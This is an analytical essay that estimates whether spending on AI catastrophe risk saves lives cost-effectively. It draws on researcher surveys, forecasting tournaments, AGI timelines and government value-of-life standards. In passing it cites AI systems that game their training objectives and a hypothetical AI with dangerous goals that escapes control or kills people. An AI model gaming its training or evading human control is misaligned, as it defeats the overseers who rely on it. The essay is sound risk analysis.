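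McMahan holds that self-interested concern passes along the chain of links between a person's earlier and later selves. If you have some reason to care about yourself at 100, and that person has some reason to care about themselves at 200, then you have some reason to care about yourself at 200. Gustafsson and Kosonen suggest multiplying the strengths of the links. If a person keeps 99% of their psychology from each year to the next, their link to their present self falls to 37% after a century and below 1% after five centuries. Even an endless life would then be worth only 99 years at full strength. This works like a 1% annual discount, so a 10% chance of a 1,400-year life multiplies the stakes by about 1.23. The size of the effect depends heavily on how fast the links fade, which nobody has measured.

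In *Identity, Prudential Concern, and Extended Lives*, Walter Glannon (2002) argues that much longer lives would be undesirable because they would severely weaken the links between a person's past and future mental states. That seems too strong. Weak links give a person less reason to look forward to the distant years, but they do not make those years bad for whoever lives them. Parfit (1982) also thought it too strong to claim that people should not care whether they live or die if survival is nothing more than such continuities.

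Extra years may also be worth less the more of them a person has. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once, although the toss wouldn't change their expected years of life. Bostrom models this with a value curve that flattens as life gets longer, using a curvature typical of health economics research. Applied to total remaining years without any discount, the curve makes a 1,400-year life worth about 14 ordinary ones instead of 35, so a 10% chance of such a life multiplies the stakes by 2.3.

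On a more extreme view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", a person who has lived about 70 years has had a complete life, so life extension would add almost nothing apart from better health. Bostrom thinks this view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. In a study he cites of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The philosopher Larry Temkin worries instead that a very long life would become boring. He says he has played his favourite rock records so often that they no longer give him much pleasure, and Gustafsson and Kosonen suggest in response that he try new music.

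The hardest objection to answer is that only some people might get the treatment. The average of 176 years is the same whether everyone has a 10% chance of a long life or a tenth of humanity is certain to get one and the rest have no chance. In the second case, nine people in ten still stand to lose only 40 years, and other people's longer lives give them no extra reason to fear a catastrophe. Bostrom sets this question aside in his paper, though he notes that citizens of the country that leads AI development might benefit more than others.

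Unequal access to life extension also distorts the comparison with bednets. If the child whom a bednet saves has only a 2% chance of treatment because she is poor, she would lose about 97 expected years of life by dying, compared with 176 years lost in the average death in an AI catastrophe. Her life then counts for little more than half as much as the average person's, only because richer people will probably keep the treatment for themselves. Someone who finds that unacceptable can assume everyone has the same chance of treatment, or leave life extension out when comparing deaths in rich and poor countries.

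### The long future through living people

Life extension can bring enormous futures back into the present-generation case, because people alive today, rather than future generations, could live in them. Gustafsson and Kosonen argue that it does, and that this is a reason to accept longtermism. Their "prudential longtermism" is the claim that the far future, meaning everything after the next 100 years, matters most to a person's own expected well-being.

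In the weak version of their claim, a person can expect more years of life after the next century than during it. Their example is a 30-year-old American who would otherwise live another 50 years. If a treatment for ageing works, that person can expect about 94 years of life in the next century and about 676 after it. The later years outweigh the earlier ones if the chance of the treatment working is above 8%, so the 10% chance in the example above would be enough. Stopping ageing would not support their strong version, in which the later years outweigh the earlier ones 10,000 to one. That would require a yearly risk of death of one in a million or less, and accidents alone make the risk far higher today.

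They extend the argument to uploading, which means scanning a brain and running it on a computer. If a copy preserves what matters in survival, someone could make many copies, each of which could be copied again. The number of future minds that a living person has reason to care about could then grow enormously. *Person affecting views may be dominated* (2019), a blog post by Carl Shulman, makes a similar argument. On many person-affecting views, only people who will exist whatever we do count. Almost any action changes which children people conceive, so nearly everyone in the distant future is excluded, but living people who survive for a very long time would still count. Shulman also raises the possibility of distant alien civilisations, whose members would exist whatever we do until our actions affected them.

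In the passage that Shulman quotes, Bostrom imagined people alive today enjoying billions of years of subjective experience, with greatly expanded mental powers. A 1% chance of a billion years gives each person 10 million expected years, 250,000 times the 40 years in the ordinary calculation. If those years count in full, the possibility of a cosmic future outweighs almost every other consideration, just as it does for longtermists. Gustafsson and Kosonen admit that this may look fanatical. They reply that people who refuse to maximise expected value are open to money pumps, sequences of trades that each look acceptable but together leave the person worse off.

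Living to about 1,400 does not have this consequence. Even if everyone were certain to get the treatment, each person would lose 35 times as many years in a catastrophe as they would now, and a modest discount on future years would reduce that to about twice as many. The cosmic stakes require uploading or something equally speculative, along with a theory of survival on which a person's copies count as that person surviving. Someone can take the possibility of 1,400-year lives seriously without giving any special weight to the possibility of surviving through copies.

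Concern for future generations and concern for much longer lives for people alive today also lead to different priorities. A longtermist has little reason to hurry, because the people who would fill the distant future can come into existence later. Living people would benefit only if the new medicine arrived before they died. Gustafsson and Kosonen therefore expect someone who cares about the far future because living people might reach it to put more money into research on ageing and to accept more risk from AI in exchange for faster progress. Lewis avoided the question by leaving very long lives out of his calculation and mentioning them only as a possible further benefit.

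## How likely and how soon a catastrophe must be

Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points saves 820,000 lives in expectation, however large the risk was beforehand. But a safety technique or a law probably removes a share of the risk rather than a fixed number of points, so it saves more lives when the risk is high. The cost of saving a life therefore depends on how likely the catastrophe is and, for anyone who counts only people alive today, on when it would happen.

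### The effect of the probability

Suppose that spending $10 billion would remove 1% of the risk of a catastrophe that would kill all 8.2 billion people. If the risk is 10%, the spending cuts it by 0.1 percentage points and saves 8.2 million lives in expectation, at about $1,200 each. If the risk is a tenth as large, each life costs ten times as much to save.

| Risk before spending | Percentage points removed | Expected lives saved | Cost per life saved |
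|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 8.2 million | $1,200 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 820,000 | $12,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 82,000 | $120,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 8,200 | $1.2 million |

In this example, the cost per life saved is $122 divided by the probability of the catastrophe. Dividing $122 by the most a funder would pay to save a life therefore gives the lowest probability at which the project is worth its cost. The Against Malaria Foundation saves a child's life for about $4,500, so the project is as cost-effective as bednets only if the risk is at least 2.7%. The US Department of Transportation values a life at $11.8 million. If that value is applied to everyone in the world, a risk of about 1 in 100,000 is enough to justify the project. If the risk is between those two thresholds, the project is worth funding but is not the best use of the money.

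Both thresholds assume that $10 billion removes 1% of the risk. If it removes only 0.1%, they rise tenfold, to 27% and 1 in 10,000. The 1% assumption is not especially generous. If the risk is 10%, it implies spending $1 billion for each 0.01 percentage point of reduction, the top of Linch's range. If the risk is 1%, it implies spending $10 billion for the same reduction.

The assumption that $10 billion removes a fixed 1% of the risk is least plausible when the risk is very high or very low. The AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of doom at 99.99%, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). At that risk the formula gives $122 a life, but someone so sure of disaster presumably thinks that hardly anything would prevent it, so $10 billion would remove far less than 1%. The risk might instead be tiny because developers will fix the problem anyway to sell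 their products, in which case extra money would achieve little. A given sum probably removes the largest share of the risk when the outcome is uncertain.

### The effect of the date

Suppose people alive today have between 0 and 80 years left, spread evenly, so that the average is 40. If a catastrophe strikes in *T* years, a share (80 − *T*)/80 of them will still be alive, and they will lose an average of (80 − *T*)/2 years each. The average loss across everyone alive today is the product of the two, (80 − *T*)²/160 years.

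| Years until the catastrophe | Share of today's people still alive | Average loss per person alive today | Cost per life-year at 10% risk | Cost per life-year at 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 40 years | $30 | $300 |
| 10 | 88% | 31 years | $40 | $400 |
| 30 | 63% | 16 years | $78 | $780 |
| 50 | 38% | 6 years | $220 | $2,200 |

The loss falls quickly with time because fewer of today's people would still be alive, and those who were would be older. The last two columns use the same $10 billion project. Bednets cost about $64 per life-year, so at a 10% risk the project is more cost-effective than bednets if the catastrophe would come within about 25 years. At a 1% risk, it is less cost-effective even if the catastrophe would come tomorrow.

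If we count everyone alive when the catastrophe strikes, each victim loses about 40 years whatever the date, because newborns replace the people who die in the meantime. A later catastrophe then counts for less only if we apply a discount rate. At 3% a year, a catastrophe in thirty years counts for 41% as much as one today. Counting only people alive today has nearly the same effect over that period, since the loss in thirty years is 39% of the loss now in the table. Over fifty years, counting only people alive today reduces the loss to 14%, compared with 23% at the 3% rate.

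The date of a catastrophe also matters less if people might live much longer. With the 10% chance of a 1,400-year life assumed earlier, a catastrophe today would take about 176 expected years of life from each person, and one in thirty years would take about 102. That is a 42% drop, compared with 61% without the chance of a longer life.

The date also changes what money can achieve. If the catastrophe is decades away, the systems that cause it may work in ways nobody has yet thought of, and research on today's systems may be useless by then. If it is two years away, there is little time to train researchers or pass laws. Suppose a project builds up evenly to its full effect over ten years, and half of its results are out of date after thirty. If the catastrophe would come in ten years, the project could protect the full 31 years of life per person. If it would come in two, the project could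 protect a fifth of 38 years, or just under 8. If it would come in thirty, the project could protect half of 16 years, also just under 8.

The shares in that example are invented, but the pattern affects what to do now. People who expect the danger in the 2050s can save some of their money until they know what the dangerous systems look like. People who expect it before 2030 don't have that option, and have more reason to back fast-acting measures, such as limits on deploying a dangerous system, than to fund doctoral students.

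### What AI researchers estimate

The best-known survey on this question is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, as she writes in the group's *FAQ* on its methods. In 2022 the median answer on extinction or disempowerment was 5%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The survey asked some of them for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 answers ranged from 0% to 100%, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). An earlier version of the 2023 survey paper (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported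 that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, gives the main results. The organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues, received 2,052 replies, and kept 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question was now 10% and the mean 18.3%. A quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more, according to Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

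The median doubled in a little over a year, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a small group moving from 5% to 10% can double the median. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave 10% or more, so the median would have been lower if just a few people in every hundred had answered differently.

For the present-generation case, the question's wording is a bigger problem than the exact median. The question sets no deadline, so a researcher who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe around 2150 can give the same answer as one who sees that chance around 2035. The 10% also combines death with permanent loss of control, as the 2022 figure did. If death accounts for half of it, the $10 billion project costs $2,400 per life saved instead of $1,200.

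Who answers also affects the result. Only one in ten researchers replied to the 2024 invitation. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because their employers now publish less at the venues AI Impacts sampled. Grace and her co-authors tested the 2023 survey for participation bias. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, critics argue that the questions promote the idea of an existential threat. A self-selected audience can give a very different answer. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard University asked people who had come to hear about AI risk a similar question, the mean answer before the event was 50.5%. The organisers changed the wording a little and asked more than two years later, but those changes alone probably can't explain a threefold difference.

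Language models' answers add no independent evidence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models answered the 2023 question. Their median was 10%, twice the median of the researchers who answered that question in 2023 and the same as the median in the 2024 survey. Language models' training text includes published estimates of the risk, so their answers probably reflect those estimates.

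*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam) describes a separate survey of over 4,000 AI researchers by a team at University College London. Only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, according to Portfolio. This is compatible with the AI Impacts survey, since someone can think a catastrophe has a 10% chance and still worry more about things that are already happening. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% of respondents thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while only 46% said so of a powerful AI with badly set goals. But anyone who rests a present-generation case on the researchers' 10% estimate also has to explain why so few researchers name existential risk as their main concern.

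### What forecasters estimate

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has asked similar questions of AI experts and "superforecasters", people who have predicted events accurately over short periods. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament the institute ran from June to October 2022, in which members of both groups made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%, and three-quarters of superforecasters gave 1% or less. Lewis assumed a 1% chance of extinction from all causes combined.

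Discussion did little to close the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned participants, all specialists, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. In the cost calculation, the first estimate gives $610 a life and the second about $100,000.

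The newest forecasts are conditional on how fast AI improves. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts for the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026. In a slow-progress scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in a rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by then.

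| Chance of catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These forecasts have dates, so the timing model can use them directly. The rapid scenario has a 1% chance of catastrophe before 2030, when the average loss would be 38 years of life; a 4% chance between 2030 and 2050, when it would be 27 years; and a 5% chance in the second half of the century, when it would be 7 years. If the risk is spread evenly within each period and the catastrophe kills everyone, the expected loss is 1.8 years for each person alive today. It would be 4 years if the whole 10% risk fell tomorrow. The second half of the century accounts for half of the probability but only a fifth of the expected loss.

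The $10 billion project then costs about $66 per life-year in the rapid scenario, nearly the same as for bednets, and about $340 in the slow one. Both figures assume that the catastrophe kills everyone. The experts' forecasts cover any catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, and if it killed only a tenth, both costs would be ten times as high.

Estimates depend heavily on the size of the event in question. The same panel put the chance of AI causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050 at 62%. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, defined as about a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A 10% chance of a million deaths means 100,000 expected deaths, while a 0.1% chance of extinction means 8.2 million.

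Some prominent people give much higher figures for the near future. Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI with human values at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10% (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). That month Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10% within a decade did not seem unreasonable (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026). He added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", and has also called such figures a "wild guess". If Hubinger is right, the $10 billion project costs about $35 per life-year, well below the figure for bednets. But Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, considers an AI catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear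 one (Axios).

### When advanced AI might arrive

The date of a catastrophe depends partly on when AI becomes capable enough to cause one. In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. That year was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. The expected wait therefore shrank from 45 years to 18 between 2016 and 2024. If a catastrophe came on the expected date, that change alone would triple the average years of life lost by people alive at the time of the survey, from about 8 to 24.

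The result depends heavily on how the organisers phrase the question. In 2024 they also asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, and the answer was 2098. That is 56 years after the 2042 answer to the question about tasks, although a machine that can do every task could presumably do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this kind of framing effect among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the risk that they attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. The average person alive today would lose about 26 years of life to a catastrophe in 2042 but only five months to one in 2098, so someone who believed the later date would have almost no selfish reason to worry.

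The institute's panel gives dates between these two. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the expert's median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster gave 2047. Living people would lose an average of 28 years of life in a catastrophe in 2039, 20 years in 2050, and 11 years in 2065.

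These dates may be too late. The institute also asked the panel to forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. Experts said 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. One software benchmark can't settle when AGI will arrive, but this result gives some reason to put more weight on the rapid scenario. A catastrophe, however, could come decades after AGI, or before it if people misuse weaker systems.

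### Whose numbers support which conclusion

The table shows the $10 billion project applied to each median. A catastrophe kills everyone in every row except the last two, where it ranges from extinction to the death of a tenth of humanity.

| Who, and when | Event | Probability | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned group of 22-person study | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | $610 |
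| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or disempowerment, no deadline | 10% | $1,200 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment, no deadline | 5% | $2,400 |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | $4,100 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | $32,000 |
| Sceptical group of 22-person study | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | $100,000 |
| Panel experts, 2026, rapid progress | More than 10% of people die, by 2100 | 10% | $1,200 to $12,000 |
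| Panel experts, 2026, slow progress | More than 10% of people die, by 2100 | 2% | $6,100 to $61,000 |

Every row is far below $11.8 million, the value American agencies put on a life, so the estimates from all of these groups, including the sceptics, support the claim that the project is worth funding by that standard. The claim that it beats bednets depends on the researchers' estimates. Those of the 2022 AI experts barely support it, and those of the superforecasters don't support it at all. Counting life-years makes the claim even harder to support, because most of the dates are well after 2040.

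The superforecasters also gave their figure a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and their view of AI has changed since then. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, they raised their estimate of AI's impact on society by 2040 about twice as much as experts did. That doesn't show that they now expect a catastrophe, since AI could have a large impact without causing one. But it makes 0.38% a poor guide to what they would answer today.

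A reader who doesn't know which group to trust can average their estimates, weighting each by how likely it seems to be right. If they give the researchers' 10% a one-in-four chance of being right and the superforecasters' 0.38% a three-in-four chance, the overall probability is 2.8%. That is just above the bednet threshold, even though the reader thinks the superforecasters are probably right, because high estimates have the most effect on this kind of average.

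Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, considers that effect misleading. Estimates of AI risk often multiply several conditional probabilities, such as the chance that people build an AI with dangerous goals and the chance that such an AI then escapes control. When each one is uncertain by several orders of magnitude, a few high combinations pull up the average. His own best estimate is about 1.6%, and he thinks it more likely than not that the true risk is below 3%. At 1.6%, the project costs $7,600 per life saved, which is more than bednets cost. Bates is right to warn that the average can differ from the typical case. But the average probability is the right number for someone who wants to save the most lives in expectation, for the same reason that the average reduction in risk was in the earlier calculations. The better question is whether the high inputs deserve any weight.

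### Whether anyone should use these probabilities

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should ignore all such probabilities. They accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, and that companies and individuals may find the forecasts useful. But they argue that nobody can justify the numbers for AI catastrophe to a sceptic, and that a democratic government needs such a justification before it restricts people's freedom.

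Narayanan and Kapoor consider how a forecaster could justify a probability of AI catastrophe. An insurer estimates the risk of a car accident from past accidents of similar drivers, but no past event resembles losing control of a superintelligent AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by counting small ones and using the physics of impacts, but no comparable theory covers technology and politics. That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, and to Narayanan and Kapoor the forecasters' written explanations in the 2022 tournament seemed like speculation that anyone might offer.

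A good track record in predicting other events might still be a reason to trust someone's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that track records cannot reveal a tendency to exaggerate rare risks. Suppose two forecasters always know the true probability, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only one event in a hundred has a probability below 1%. On those events, the better forecaster gains only about 0.01 on the logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy, so the advantage averaged over all events is about 0.0001. Chance variation in the scores is so much larger that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would be ahead.

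That calculation assumes the two forecasters predict different events. If they predicted the same ones, most of the chance variation would cancel, and around 100,000 forecasts would be enough. That is still more than anyone could make, so the argument holds. But it shows only that a bias would go undetected, not whether one exists.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasts of existential risk from AI tend to be too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster also gets an infinite penalty for giving 0% to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose a higher figure. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters might underestimate the risk for other reasons, but they set these aside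 because they think the people who want to restrict AI have to justify their numbers.

The economist Joshua Gans gives a reason for a low estimate that doesn't depend on who is forecasting. The usual explanation for why a superintelligent AI would kill people is that they threaten its existence. Gans argues that people refuse to slow AI down because they value it so much, so they would have no reason to threaten it, and it would have no reason to kill them. But people might well want to switch off a particular system that pursued the wrong goals, even if they valued AI in general. The argument also covers only one motive, and an AI could kill people as a side effect of something else it was doing.

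In the August 2024 podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??*, the host of Doom Debates accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, which treats a probability as a degree of belief that a person can hold about any event. This reply misses most of their case, since they don't deny that people have such beliefs. But it does bring out a difficulty for them, because a government that does nothing about AI risk is acting as though the risk were low, and it has no better evidence for a low estimate than others have for a high one.

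A stronger reply is that the decision seldom needs a precise number. In his newsletter, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, discussed the method of a doctoral researcher who recommends setting the thresholds first, because a probability of doom matters only in relation to a particular decision. For the $10 billion project, the threshold is 1 in 100,000 at the American value of a life. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her figure was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor give no estimate of their own, but they write that hers is about a thousand times higher than a figure they would call optimistic. A thousandth of 15% is 0.015%, and at that probability the project still costs only about $810,000 a life.

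Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that if a 1% risk of billions of deaths were credible, governments should raise spending by orders of magnitude and consider stopping AI development. The main dispute is therefore over the lower bound on the probability. They would answer that no evidence sets the bound at 0.015%, or at any other figure, and that nobody spends billions on preventing an alien invasion merely because its probability isn't exactly zero. A lower bound does need its own justification, but there are reasons to worry about AI that have no equivalent for an alien invasion. AI systems have found unintended ways to score well in training, and companies are trying to build far more capable ones. These reasons are enough to make a figure below 1 in 100,000 look overconfident, but they help much less in deciding between 1% and 5%, the range that matters for the comparison with bednets.

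The same limit applies to the view of one reader of Hanania's essay, who thinks that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies. The project costs $6,100 per life saved at 2% and about $720 at 17%. Both are excellent value by the standards of rich governments, but only the second is better value than the best health charities. Another reader points out that some of the low forecasts probably assume that governments will ban or restrict dangerous AI. If so, those forecasts are not a reason to oppose regulation, because they depend on it.

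Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to adopt policies that work across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. One reader of their essay asked how they could be confident of that if forecasts about AI are so unreliable. The same doubt applies to the case for spending money on AI risk, because the thresholds above hold only if the money lowers the risk. A very low threshold doesn't help if nobody knows whether a measure makes things better or worse.

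Another reader raised a related problem with the baseline for measuring the risk. Climate scientists can compare a world with measures against emissions to one without them. But companies already try to make their AI systems controllable because customers want products that do as they are told, so there is no clear picture of AI development without safety work. An estimate of the probability of catastrophe that already includes this work may therefore rest on different assumptions about what everyone else will do than the guess that $10 billion would remove 1% of that probability.

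The more a measure costs, the more likely a catastrophe must also be to justify it. If a policy costs $1 trillion and removes a tenth of the risk, the probability of catastrophe must be about 1 in 10,000 to justify the policy at the American value of a life, and 27% for the policy to match bednets. Spending a few hundred million dollars on research requires far less certainty than holding back a whole industry, so the unreliability of the forecasts counts most against the most expensive proposals.

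## What governments pay to save a life

The claim that AI risk is worth funding by ordinary government standards depends on valuing a life at about $12 million, the figure used in the earlier thresholds. Governments often spend much less than that to prevent a death, and sometimes much more. Economists get the figure by studying small, everyday dangers such as road accidents and hazardous jobs, and it is unclear whether it can apply to a disaster that might kill everyone.

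### How economists derive the value

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is based on what people will pay to make their own deaths slightly less likely. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, from the environmental economics research group Resources for the Future, gives a simple example. If people will pay $10 on average to cut their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, then 100,000 of them would together pay $1 million, and one fewer of them would die on average. The VSL is therefore $1 million. The life is "statistical" because nobody knows whose death the money prevents.

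Most American estimates come from wages. Suppose that two jobs require the same skills and hours, but the more dangerous one kills one extra worker in 10,000 each year and pays $1,420 a year more. Ten thousand workers in the dangerous job then receive $14.2 million in extra pay for one expected extra death, so the VSL is $14.2 million. Real jobs differ in more than danger, so economists use data on many workers to estimate how much pay rises with the death rate after allowing for factors such as education, experience and industry.

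Wage studies work only if workers know how dangerous their jobs are and could take safer ones. People who mind danger least are the most likely to take dangerous jobs, so their extra pay may be less than others would demand. Economists can instead look at what people pay for bicycle helmets, smoke alarms and airbags, or use surveys to ask what they would pay to reduce a risk. According to Shulman and Thornley, European agencies rely mostly on surveys. Surveys can include retired people, whom wage studies miss, but the questions are hypothetical. If someone would pay the same sum to cut their risk of death by 1 in 10,000 as by 1 in 100,000, the second answer implies a value of a statistical life ten times as high as the first.

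When regulators first used the value of a statistical life (VSL) in the 1960s and 1970s, they calculated it from the earnings a person would lose by dying, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank. That method gives almost no value to saving a retired person. Measuring what people will pay to reduce their risk of death avoids this problem. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development recently reviewed 277 studies that do this, covering 49 countries.

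### Current figures

For transport policy, the US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The department updates this figure, given in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), every year for inflation and growth in real incomes. Other American agencies use similar figures. For 2021, the Department of Transportation used $11.8 million, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about $12.2 million, and the Department of Health and Human Services about $12.1 million. These are central estimates, and the Department of Transportation's range for 2021 was about $7 million to $16.5 million.

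Health systems usually limit what they will pay per quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), a year of life weighted by health. American researchers often cite a limit of $50,000, which became popular in the mid-1990s. Adjusting it for inflation and economic growth gives more than $100,000. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides which treatments the health service should offer, has long recommended £20,000 to £30,000. The table converts each figure to the amount for saving someone with 40 healthy years left, without discounting.

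| Standard | Per life-year | Per life |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Transportation, 2025 | $355,000 | $14.2 million |
| Common American health limit, updated | $100,000 | $4 million |
| Common American health limit, original | $50,000 | $2 million |
| NICE | £20,000 to £30,000 | £0.8 million to £1.2 million |

The choice of standard can therefore change the value of a life about tenfold. Lewis's estimate of $9,200 per life-year for reducing extinction risk meets all of these standards. Replacing the 2021 VSL with the 2025 one makes little difference. The $10 billion project that removes 1% of the risk breaks even if the risk is about 1 in 116,000, instead of 1 in 97,000.

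Some officials also think the way people die should affect the VSL. The EPA and the UK Treasury have each recommended a higher VSL for cancer than for accidents, because dying of cancer tends to be more unpleasant. Shulman and Thornley suggest the same reasoning applies to deaths from engineered pandemics and nuclear winter. It is harder to apply to an AI catastrophe, because nobody knows how one would kill people.

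Officials don't treat the value of a statistical life (VSL) as a strict test of whether to act. In a memo on the US Coast Guard's website, they remind government economists that measured costs and benefits alone shouldn't decide whether a regulation is justified. Laws sometimes require a rule that fails a cost-benefit test or forbid one that passes.

### What has changed in the United States since 2025

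American agencies analyse regulations under Circular A-4, instructions from the White House budget office. The Biden administration replaced the 2003 version in November 2023. The replacement lowered the main discount rate from 3% to 2% and dropped a second rate of 7%, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* explains that the new version also recommended counting effects worldwide and weighting costs and benefits differently depending on whom they affect.

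President Trump reversed this on 31 January 2025 with an executive order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (White House, 2025), which told the budget office to bring back the 2003 version. OIRA's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192* confirms that agencies must again use discount rates of both 3% and 7%. In April 2025 the budget director also restored the 1992 instructions for analysing federal programmes, in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025). Those instructions would apply to a grant programme for AI safety research.

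The discount rate matters more the later a catastrophe would come. At today's VSL, preventing a death in thirty years is worth $7.8 million at 2%, $5.9 million at 3% and $1.9 million at 7%. Preventing a death in ten years is worth $11.6 million, $10.6 million and $7.2 million at the same rates. The old rules therefore weaken the case for preventing a catastrophe in the 2050s much more than the case for preventing one in the 2030s.

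The EPA made a more radical change. For decades it had put a money value on the deaths that its air pollution rules prevented, but in January 2026 it stopped doing so for fine particles and ozone in its analysis of a rule on gas turbines. The rule is small, and the EPA expected it to cover 237 new turbines by 2032 and raise costs for only 12 of them (EPA, 2026). But the EPA had previously estimated that cleaning up fine particles saved more than 230,000 lives a year, according to GBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026), so the same approach could matter a great deal in larger rules.

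The EPA argued that its old estimates gave the public a false sense of precision, and said it would not value these benefits in money "until the Agency is confident enough in the modeling". Its press secretary said it was still considering health effects. Mother Jones' *Trump’s EPA is using this sneaky tactic* (2026), an opinion article whose writers consider the policy illegal, reports that by August 2026 the EPA had taken the same approach to rules on vehicles, power plants and wood products. It also reports that the agency had stopped estimating the number of lives saved.

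Economists at Resources for the Future reply that the EPA had always reported the uncertainty in its estimates and that outside scientists had repeatedly reviewed its methods. They also point out that the EPA still counts the costs to industry, which are uncertain too, and that its turbine analysis spent only six lines on the uncertainty in those costs. W. Kip Viscusi, an economist who helped develop the government's method for valuing risks to life, called a zero value for expected lives saved "unprecedented", according to Carrier Management (2026).

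The courts may settle part of the dispute. The EPA also put no dollar value on health benefits when it repealed stricter limits on mercury from power plants, and environmental groups and several states have sued over the repeal, according to National Law Review's *The EPA’s MATS Repeal May Signal a Broader Shift on Ancillary Benefits* (2026). Courts have required the agency to consider both costs and benefits, but Jeffrey Holmstead, a former EPA official, told NPR in the story GBH republished that no enforceable rule specifies how.

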